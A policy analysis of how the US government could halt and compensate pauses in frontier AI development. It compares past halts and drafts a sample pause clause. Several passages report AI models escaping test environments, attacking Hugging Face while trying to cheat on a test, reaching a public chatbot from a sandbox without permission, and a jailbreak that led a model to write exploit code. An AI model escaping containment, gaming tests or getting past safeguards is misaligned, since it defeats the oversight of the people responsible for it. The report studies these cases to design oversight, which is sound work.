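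A land lease is also not a contract to buy AI research, so the FAR stop-work clause would not normally apply. Any power to halt computing would have to come from the lease or another law. Leases of military land, which come under a different statute, must let the government revoke them at any time unless officials decide to omit that right. But revoking a lease is closer to termination than to a pause, and lenders are unlikely to finance a multibillion-dollar building if an official can close it without paying. They might accept a 90-day halt if the government covered the rent.

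The government may have more control over the campus through its electricity supply. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* reports that the US government will own the planned 9.2-gigawatt gas plant next to the campus. The existing grid will mainly supply the first 800 megawatts, and the rest will depend on new plants. Cutting the supply would affect every building that relied on it, including those on private land.

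Cutting electricity is a crude way to pause training, because the same buildings may also serve ChatGPT customers, who could lose service too. A better arrangement would let OpenAI choose which chips to shut down and require it to prove that the training had stopped. The government would also need a contractual right to reduce the supply, or it might owe damages for failing to deliver power it had sold.

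Local officials might also oppose a halt. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding list of terms with SB Energy on November 18. The terms, which the county published for comment (Pike County, 2026), would give schools and other local bodies roughly $11 million to $14 million a year for each operating building. The county would want to know whether a building left idle for 90 days still counted as operating.

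## What happened when the government halted research, contracts and AI models?

No agency appears to have used a stop-work order to pause development of a frontier AI model. The closest precedents are four halts since 2014, which affected risky virus research, foreign aid projects, two of Anthropic's models and the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's products. Officials relied on a different legal power each time, and only some of the foreign aid contractors had a standard right to payment for the delay.

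### The 2014 pause on risky virus research

On October 17, 2014, the White House announced that federal agencies would stop funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Such experiments are one kind of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new abilities, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011, two laboratories had alarmed many scientists by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had several accidents, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax.

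The government needed no new law because it was the funder, and nobody has a right to a new grant. It asked scientists with existing grants and laboratories using private money to pause voluntarily. Scientists with federal grants had an obvious reason to agree, since next year's money would come from the same agency. Privately funded laboratories had much less reason to, and nobody seems to have counted how many complied.

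The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Some of the exempted projects adapted the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers needed an adapted virus to test drugs and vaccines. The pause had initially stopped some of the most useful work against MERS, one of the diseases that worried officials.

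It was also hard to decide which experiments counted. In 2016, NIH concluded that the pause did not cover a project in which EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, and its partners in Wuhan, China, combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. But NIH required the researchers to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to report a worrying result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. The condition was sensible, but NIH depended on the researchers to report when a virus had passed the limit.

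The pause had no end date. It was supposed to last until the government had a policy for reviewing such experiments, which took more than three years. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017. A federal panel then had to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. Flu researchers had also underestimated how long their own pause would last when they agreed to stop for 60 days in January 2012. That pause lasted a year.

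Nobody compensated the laboratories for the lost time. Many scientists could continue other work under their grants, but a graduate student whose thesis depended on a halted experiment would have needed a new topic.

President Trump went further in an executive order on May 5, 2025. He told agencies to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research, which the order defined more broadly to cover any infectious agent or toxin. He also told them to end funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. By summer, NIH had told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, reportedly including studies of tuberculosis. The White House had 120 days to write a replacement policy but missed the September deadline.

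The 2025 order attaches conditions to work the government does not fund. Institutions that take federal life-sciences grants must certify that they don't take part in dangerous gain-of-function research abroad, whoever pays for it. Those that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new grants for up to five years. This is a serious threat to a university that depends on federal grants. For privately funded research in the United States, the order could only direct officials to develop a strategy and, where they lacked authority, propose legislation.

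### The stop-work orders of 2025

Of the four halts, only the stop-work orders of early 2025 used the FAR clause, though officials also sent some to companies whose contracts did not contain it. On January 20, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in new foreign aid so that officials could review it. Four days later, the State Department extended the halt to existing programs, with exceptions including emergency food aid. USAID's contractors and grant recipients around the world then received stop-work orders.

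The orders took effect within days, but the government also stopped paying what it owed for earlier work. Chemonics, one of USAID's largest contractors, said in court papers that it had more than $100 million in unpaid invoices. It furloughed about 750 people, well over half of its US staff.

Contractors at agencies other than USAID also had trouble getting paid, including some that had not received a stop-work order. In March 2025, Panichelli, a lawyer at McCarter & English, described complaints from a number of federal contractors in *Government Contracts Alert*. Panichelli wrote that some agencies told companies with undisputed bills to keep working and absorb the costs until a new government payment system was ready, while others told them to file a claim. A contracting officer normally has 60 days to decide a claim but can take longer, and a company that loses can appeal to a board or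 the Court of Federal Claims.

Panichelli warned that companies that had received stop-work orders had to cut costs while staying ready to restart within a reasonable time. A company that furloughed its specialists might not get them back. Subcontractors were in an even weaker position because they can't claim directly from the government and depend on the main contractor to recover their costs.

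Several aid organizations and companies sued. In February, a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to pay for work completed before February 13, which the government estimated at nearly $2 billion. On March 5, the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block the order. The judge later refused to reinstate the canceled awards. In September, in another part of the litigation, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in aid that Congress had approved.

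By then the government had permanently ended most of the stopped work. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced on March 10 that the administration was canceling about 5,200 contracts, or 83% of USAID's programs. The government had gone from a pause for review to mass termination in less than seven weeks. Critics suspected that officials had made up their minds before the review began, in which case they should have sent termination notices from the start.

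The lawsuits recovered money for work already done, not compensation for the stop. Contractors had to seek payment for idle staff and broken leases through termination settlements, which companies negotiate individually. No public total of those recoveries appears to exist. USAID was also dismissing nearly all its staff, including people who would have processed the settlements.

The stop-work clause gave contractors a right to compensation but didn't ensure that the government would pay promptly. Anthropic or Google could survive a year without the money, but a small company that labels training data for one of them might go bankrupt while waiting.

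### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations that defend important software and infrastructure could use it. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

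News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, except permanent US residents, who are not legally defined as foreign persons.

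The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Activity | From June 12 | From June 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of Fable 5 | Off worldwide | Still off |
| Use of Mythos 5 by outside organizations | Off worldwide | Allowed for approved organizations |
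| Use by Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred for both models | Allowed for Mythos 5 |
| Use of Anthropic's other models | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Training of new models | Not restricted directly | Not restricted directly |

The order restricted who could access the two models but did not require Anthropic to stop research. It may still have slowed the company's work a little, because foreign researchers lost access to its best models for two weeks. Of the four halts, this one came closest to interrupting frontier development. If Commerce sent a similar letter about a model still in training, the developer might have to take some of its researchers off the project.

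Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Lawfare explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule would need. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control office, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and did not have to.

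Commerce acted quickly, but on a doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, or remote access to one, as subject to these controls. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power.

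Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call a chat with Fable 5 a release of the technology, because the user never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay counters that the rules on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

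The order was also much broader than its stated reason required. Officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the license requirement applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left little for a court to decide.

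The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Kessler maintained that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and the administration complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

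Two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick in a letter whether anyone had first invited Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and what the company had to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A contract could settle these questions in advance.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and the models were available again the next day. His letter said Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing its models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, though it interrupts harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government computing power for joint research and earlier access to its most capable new models.

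The government can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define when doing so would be justified and provides no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic and its customers bore the cost of the shutdown. In May the company's revenue was more than $47 billion a year, so 18 days of sales came to about $2.3 billion. The loss was probably a small part of that, since the two models had been available for only three days and customers could return to older ones. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors later that year that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business.

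The shutdown may have ended quickly partly because Anthropic was not compensated. It was losing sales every day, which gave it a strong reason to build the filter and make promises. A developer paid in full for a pause would be under less pressure to fix the problem, although it would still worry about competitors.

The shutdown also affected companies that had received no order. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model after discussions with the government, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and it was almost certainly aware of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models.

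A more frightening incident followed in July. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one an unreleased research prototype, had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Spencer Fane's long account of the incident does not mention any order to halt OpenAI's work. Export controls would have been an awkward way to halt it, because the danger arose inside the company, before outsiders had access to the prototype.

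### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down over the "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused them because it believes that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. He also said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon made the designation under two separate laws, which is why two courts could later reach opposite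 results.

The halt was announced in a day but took months to carry out. Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products because Claude was already part of systems for intelligence analysis and planning. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved and that he expected to finish that month. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

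Anthropic sued in California and Washington, DC, on March 9. On March 26, the California judge temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's directive. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic to its list of approved suppliers. On August 27, the same judge permanently struck down that designation, along with Hegseth's ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic. The judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on how agencies make decisions.

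The appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the second designation. The majority considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

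Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts by mid-March (Axios' *AI+ Government*, 2026). But the company's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and May, and Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US store the day after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic might have earned much more without the dispute, but that is hard to prove.

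The Pentagon probably never considered a paid pause, and it isn't clear that its agreement with Anthropic allowed one. A pause would also have been of little use, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept different terms, and they would still have disagreed after a 90-day stop. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million when it signed the agreement, so stopping the work would have put hardly any pressure on Anthropic, whereas the designation threatened the company's business with every defense contractor.

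The Pentagon also depended on Claude, and an immediate stop would have taken it away from military analysts before they had a replacement. Officials who fear suddenly losing a model in the middle of an operation are unlikely to order a stop themselves unless they can exempt military use.

This dispute is weak evidence of how officials would act in a safety emergency, because the Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions on AI and did not want to slow Anthropic's research. The Commerce case is more relevant because those officials were worried about what a model could do. They chose an order that cost the government almost nothing, but they had no known right to a paid pause, so their choice doesn't show whether they would have used one.

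The California ruling suggests one limit on a contractual pause. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the government generally can't end a contract to punish the contractor's speech. A developer that received a pause order soon after criticizing the administration could similarly argue that the order punished its speech, even if its contract let the government stop work without giving a reason.

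### How the four halts compare

| | Virus research, 2014 | Foreign aid, 2025 | Export controls, 2026 | Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Control over federal grants | Executive order and terms of the awards | Export control law | Presidential directive and two supply chain laws |
| Speed | Immediate for new funding | Days | About 90 minutes | Announced in a day, carried out over months |
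| What stopped | 21 projects, then 11 | Most USAID programs | Two models, for all users | Government use of Anthropic's products |
| Who bore the cost | Laboratories | Contractors, with a right to claim under the stop-work clause | Anthropic and its customers | Anthropic, and the Pentagon as it switched suppliers |
| How it ended | New review rules after 38 months | Mostly in termination | Safety commitments after 18 days | One designation struck down, one upheld |

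The length of each halt depended largely on what officials were waiting for. Anthropic could build a filter for one jailbreak in less than three weeks, but the government needed more than three years to decide how to review dangerous virus experiments. A 90-day stop would probably be long enough to fix a known fault in a model, but far too short to write rules for a new kind of AI.

The 2014 pause is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to halt dangerous research, because it stopped experiments before they produced anything dangerous. It worked largely because the scientists depended on federal money. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so they are much like the private laboratories that the White House could only ask to pause.

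Officials generally used powers they already had and that cost little to use. A paid pause is most likely to be useful where those powers don't apply. Suppose a developer trains a model in the United States with private money, and the model starts to behave dangerously in internal tests. The government has no grant to withhold and no product to stop buying. An export control letter might keep some foreign researchers away from the model, but their American colleagues could continue the training run. An agency could use a contract to stop the run only if the developer had already agreed to a clause covering it.

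## What would a paid pause clause for AI need to say, and who would accept it?

A paid pause clause for AI would need to cover the developer's private training, define what starts and ends a pause, and set the price in advance. The FAR stop-work clause does none of this. A competent lawyer could draft the missing terms fairly easily, but it would be much harder to persuade a leading developer to sign them, because federal contracts bring in little of its revenue and it could lose its lead by pausing.

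### What starts a pause, and who decides

Under the FAR clause, the contracting officer can stop work at any time without giving a reason. That is reasonable when the agency is buying the work. A developer is unlikely to give the government the same power over research that private investors fund, so a pause clause needs to state what would trigger a pause.

Some triggers for a pause are events that both sides can check quickly. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, an OpenAI agent found a way to send queries to a public chatbot on September 20, 2026, from a test environment where internet access was not permitted. A clause that allowed a pause whenever a model reached an outside system without permission would have covered this incident.

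Test results can also serve as triggers, though they are easier to dispute. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and work resumes once set safety thresholds are met. An agency and a developer would have to agree on the tests and passing scores before signing, because they are unlikely to agree during an emergency.

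Any list of triggers will miss some dangers. For those, the clause could allow a shorter pause, perhaps 14 days, if a cabinet secretary personally approves it.

The agency also has to find out about incidents. OpenAI disclosed the September escape itself, but a company that expected a forced halt after each disclosure might disclose less. The clause would need a deadline for reporting incidents, and paying for the halt would give companies less reason to withhold reports.

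Few contracting officers could judge whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests new models, could make the technical finding, and the officer could then issue the order. The developer would want a quick appeal, perhaps to a small panel of engineers that both sides chose in advance, as on some large construction projects. The pause would continue during the appeal.

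### Which work stops

The FAR clause covers only the work the contract calls for. A pause clause would need to define the covered work to include training that the developer pays for itself. The simplest definition is any training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing. The clause should also cover copies of a partly trained model, and the developer's parent and affiliates should sign it.

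A pause clause may need to cover running models as well as training them. During its second pause, OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models, as one of its safety leads explained in a post that Kahn quotes. An order that halted only training would have let the company keep running the agent that had just escaped.

During a pause, the developer should still be able to serve customers with models it has already released, fix security flaws and run safety tests on the paused model. The clause would have to define these exceptions narrowly, because a developer that could decide what counts as safety research might classify much of its work that way.

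### How a pause ends

A FAR stop-work order lasts up to 90 days, and the work then restarts even if the problem is unsolved. A clause for AI could begin with 30 days and let the agency renew the pause twice without the developer's consent. Each time, the agency would have to show that the danger remained.

Time alone is a poor test of whether a developer is ready to restart. OpenAI paused training for two weeks from late July after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it announced better security on August 18. The next escape came about a month later. The company then made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and on doing more red-teaming. It also expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

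Those are sensible conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under a pause clause, an outside evaluator could repeat the test the model failed. If the evaluator did not answer a complete request within ten days, the developer could restart. This would protect the developer from an agency that had lost interest or was deliberately slow.

Someone also has to check that the developer has stopped. The FAR stop-work clause gives officials no right to see what a developer's own chips are doing, so a pause clause would have to require the developer to provide computing records and allow visits to its data centers. Because the records could reveal how it trains its models, the developer might show them more readily to an independent auditor than to the government. Six large AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs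 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An agency could also have those auditors confirm a pause.

### Federal clauses that stop unsafe work without paying

Federal contracts already contain clauses that let officials stop dangerous work, usually at the contractor's expense.

| Clause | What allows a stop | When work can restart | What the contractor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction safety (FAR 52.236-13) | The contractor does not promptly correct a violation or serious danger after a warning | After satisfactory correction | No extra money or time |
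| Energy Department safety (970.5223-1) | The contractor does not resolve a violation, or causes substantial harm or imminent danger | When the contracting officer allows it | No extra time, fee or damages |
| Health research on people (352.270-4b) | The contractor breaks the rules that protect research subjects | After correction, unless the agency terminates the contract | The agency can suspend payments too |

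The construction clause, *Accident Prevention* (1991), gives the contractor a chance to fix the problem first. The officer can warn the contractor orally and confirm the warning in writing, and can stop the work only if the contractor fails or refuses to act promptly. The same approach would suit many AI problems, such as a faulty network setting that engineers can correct in an afternoon, but it would be too slow for a model that was already attacking other companies.

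The health-research clause, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2015), lets an official suspend the work by telephone, without warning, and confirm the suspension in writing. If the contractor misses the deadline for correcting the problem, the agency can end the contract after consulting the government office that oversees research on people.

The Energy Department's *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000) is a contract clause for the companies that run its laboratories. It rules out an extra fee and damages for a stoppage but doesn't mention ordinary costs, which the department generally reimburses, so it may be less harsh than it looks. But it leaves the restart to the contracting officer's discretion and sets no deadline. A private developer with billions of dollars of chips would be very unlikely to accept those restart terms.

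The Energy clause also requires the laboratory operator to identify hazards and agree with the department on safety conditions before work begins. Another health-research clause, *Restriction on Use of Human Subjects* (2015), bars a contractor from starting research on people, or spending contract money on it, until an ethics board approves it. An AI agreement could likewise require a developer to pass a security check before a large training run. Delaying a run before it starts would often cost less than interrupting it, because the developer could plan other work for the chips.

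These clauses make the contractor pay because it is supposed to control the hazard. An AI clause could adopt part of this principle by making the developer bear the cost of a pause if it skipped a required test. If the developer followed every agreed safety rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the government would pay. The two sides would often disagree about fault, so the clause should let the pause go ahead before they settle who pays.

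### Three ways to pay

Private training has no contract price for an equitable adjustment to change, so a pause clause needs its own payment rule.

Suppose a training run uses chips and staff that cost $4 million a day. During a pause, the developer can move half of them to permitted work, such as serving customers, so the idle half costs $2 million a day. The agency could pay that actual cost, a fixed rate of $2.5 million a day, or an annual retainer of $20 million for the right to order up to 90 days of pauses. It could also combine a smaller retainer with a lower daily rate.

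| Payment rule | Year with no pause | Year with a 30-day pause | Year with a 90-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual idle cost | $0 | $60 million | $180 million |
| Fixed rate of $2.5 million a day | $0 | $75 million | $225 million |
| Retainer of $20 million a year | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Retainer of $8 million, plus $1 million a day | $8 million | $38 million | $98 million |

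Paying the developer's actual costs is the fairest rule in principle, but the agency would have to audit thousands of chips and employees. The developer would also have little reason to find other work for them, since the government would pay for any that sat idle. Without a cap, the agency would be making an open-ended promise to pay, which the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids.

A fixed rate avoids the audit and rewards the developer for keeping its idle costs down, but the rate has to be roughly right. In this example, the developer would make a $45 million profit on a 90-day pause. Developers' computing budgets are growing so fast that a rate that was generous at signing could be far too low a year later, so the clause would need a formula for updating it.

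A retainer resembles the payments that grid operators make to factories that stand ready to cut their power use. It gives the agency a predictable bill. If a 90-day pause would leave the developer with $180 million in idle costs and has a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected cost is $18 million a year, so a $20 million retainer is about fair. But the developer would still lose $160 million in a year with a pause. The agency would pay nothing extra for each day of a pause, so officials would have little financial reason to keep it short.

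The combined rule is probably the best of the four. At the same 10% chance, the agency would pay an average of $17 million a year. The developer would still lose $82 million in a year with a 90-day pause, so it would have good reason to avoid one. The agency would pay more for each extra day, and it could set aside the full $98 million when it signed.

These sums are for a single training run. If a 90-day pause of Anthropic's research would cost $6 billion to $9 billion, as estimated earlier, a fair retainer at the same 10% chance would be $600 million to $900 million a year. That is at least three times the maximum value of the company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

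Federal law also generally forbids agencies to pay for things before receiving them, so an agency could pay the retainer at the end of each month for the right to pause during that month. The Pentagon's statute for research under other transaction agreements, however, allows advance payments.

### Could an agency buy this promise?

An agency can buy only what the law allows. Ordinary procurement contracts are for supplies or services that the government will use, and a company's promise to leave its own chips idle doesn't fit that description easily. Congress has passed a law to pay for inactivity before. The Conservation Reserve Program, created by statute in 1985, pays farmers to take fragile land out of production, typically for 10 to 15 years. Without a similar law for AI, an agency would have a stronger legal basis if it bought something it clearly needed, such as early access to test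 new models, and made the pause one of the terms.

Requiring the clause in every federal AI contract would be riskier. In 2021, President Biden required many federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. Three federal appeals courts concluded that he had probably exceeded his powers over procurement, though a fourth disagreed. A developer could similarly argue that an agency was using its purchasing power to regulate research it wasn't buying.

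A developer that regretted signing might also invoke the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government generally can't require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even a benefit it was free to refuse. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that fought HIV abroad with federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court objected that the rule affected what the groups could say outside the funded program.

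A pause on private training would also cover work the government isn't funding. But the developer would first have to show that the Constitution protects training a model, perhaps as speech, which is far from settled. The government would have a better defense if it paid a negotiated price for the pause than if it threatened to withhold unrelated contracts. Courts have enforced some promises that restrict speech much more directly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writings before publication.

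### Would a court enforce the pause?

If a developer kept training during a pause, money would be a poor remedy. If it trained for 20 days of the pause and nothing went wrong, the government might struggle to prove any loss. If something went badly wrong, the developer might not be able to pay for the damage.

The clause could set the damages for a breach in advance, but courts enforce such terms only if the amount is a reasonable forecast of the harm, not a penalty. The agency would be safer if it paid the daily rate only after an auditor had confirmed that the chips were idle. If they were not, it could withhold the money, though this would do little to deter a developer that expected to make billions from its next model.

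*Snepp* suggests a stronger remedy. The Court made Snepp, a former CIA officer, give the government his profits from a book he had published without permission. A pause clause could similarly entitle the government to the profits from any model a developer trained in defiance of an order. Courts might be less willing to enforce this against an ordinary company, since Snepp had held a position of special trust.

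The most useful remedy would be a court order to stop training. Judges generally issue such orders only when money would not be enough, and the government would have a good argument that the release of a dangerous model can't be undone. They are also more willing to order someone to stop doing something than to perform a complicated task. A judge can grant a temporary order within days or even hours, but would want evidence of the danger, which is another reason to define the trigger precisely.

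The type of agreement affects which court the government could use. Other transaction agreements are outside the Contract Disputes Act, so the government could probably go straight to an ordinary federal court for an order.

### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration, and no agency or developer has used it. It assumes an other transaction agreement and the combined payment rule.

1. **Parties.** The Developer, its parent and every affiliate that trains AI models shall sign this agreement.
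2. **Trigger.** The Agreements Officer may order a pause if a covered model enters an outside computer system without permission, or if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation finds that it exceeds a danger threshold in Annex A. For any other serious danger, the Secretary may order one pause of up to 14 days. The Developer shall report possible triggers within 24 hours.
3. **Work.** The Developer shall stop training and running the models named in the order, and shall not train copies of them. It may run the safety tests in Annex B and continue to serve customers with released models.
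4. **Duration.** A pause under Annex A or for unauthorized access lasts up to 30 days. The Officer may extend it twice, by up to 30 days each time, if the Evaluator finds that the danger remains. All pauses together may not exceed 90 days in a year unless the Developer agrees.
5. **Payment.** The Government shall pay $8 million a year for this right, and $1 million for each day of a pause. It owes no daily payment if the Developer's breach of the safety rules in Annex C caused the pause.
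6. **Inspection.** The Developer shall give the Evaluator its computing records and access to its data centers. The Evaluator shall keep this information confidential.
7. **Restart.** The Developer may restart when the Evaluator confirms that it has fixed the problem, or if the Evaluator does not answer a complete request within ten days.
8. **Breach.** A Developer that violates an order forfeits the daily payments and owes the Government its profits from the forbidden work. The Government may also ask a federal court to order compliance. Neither side may end this agreement during a pause.

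A real clause would be much longer, mostly because of the annexes. The danger thresholds in Annex A would probably take longer to negotiate than everything else combined.

### What AI companies have agreed to so far

The leading companies have shown they will sign safety commitments, but not ones that let the government stop their work. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, the companies should also fix the problems they find.

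The Accord does not commit anyone to pause, sets no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On December 3, the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of its goals, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the Accord as nonbinding. The companies have therefore accepted outside scrutiny but still control what happens afterward.

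Many people at these companies want to go further. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called in June for a legal power to block dangerous uses of AI. It predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

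If the companies agreed among themselves to pause, they could break antitrust law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a lawsuit that four subscribers to AI products filed on September 18. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to one company slowing down alone, or to the companies asking the government for regulation.

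A signed agreement to pause would be much stronger evidence of a binding deal than a few public statements, which look like fairly weak evidence. Felstead explains that when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an argument by a professional engineers' association that price competition would endanger public safety. A company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damages.

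Separate contracts with the government would carry less antitrust risk than a deal among developers, but they would still carry some. If Anthropic had to pause only if OpenAI did too, a plaintiff could argue that the competitors were just using the government contracts to agree with one another. Felstead sees a similar problem in a plan under which each developer would sign with the same auditor. The government could reduce this risk by setting the terms itself, negotiating with each company separately and not making one company's duty depend on another's.

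Felstead points out that a statute requiring developers to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem. A contract that companies are free to refuse would not remove it. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has ruled out supporting an antitrust exemption for the companies. The Defense Production Act is another possibility. It gives companies an antitrust defense when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defense. But the government would have to argue that slowing AI development helps national defense, which the current administration is unlikely to do.

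### Why a developer might sign

A developer might value the certainty of a pause clause more than the payment. Unlike the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, a contract could provide clear triggers, a time limit and a test for restarting. But one agency's contract generally can't prevent another agency from using its legal powers, so a developer that signed might still receive a similar order from Commerce.

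Payment would help most if the pause were short and covered a single model. Payment would also make the pause easier to explain to shareholders. But OpenAI has already paused twice without payment, so the government could pay for pauses that would have happened anyway. The companies most willing to sign may also be the most willing to stop on their own.

A developer's best reason to sign would be that its competitors had signed too. In their July statement, AI employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani reports. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but each fears being the only one to cooperate. Government contracts could solve part of this problem by giving every leading developer the same terms,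 with each agreement taking effect on its own.

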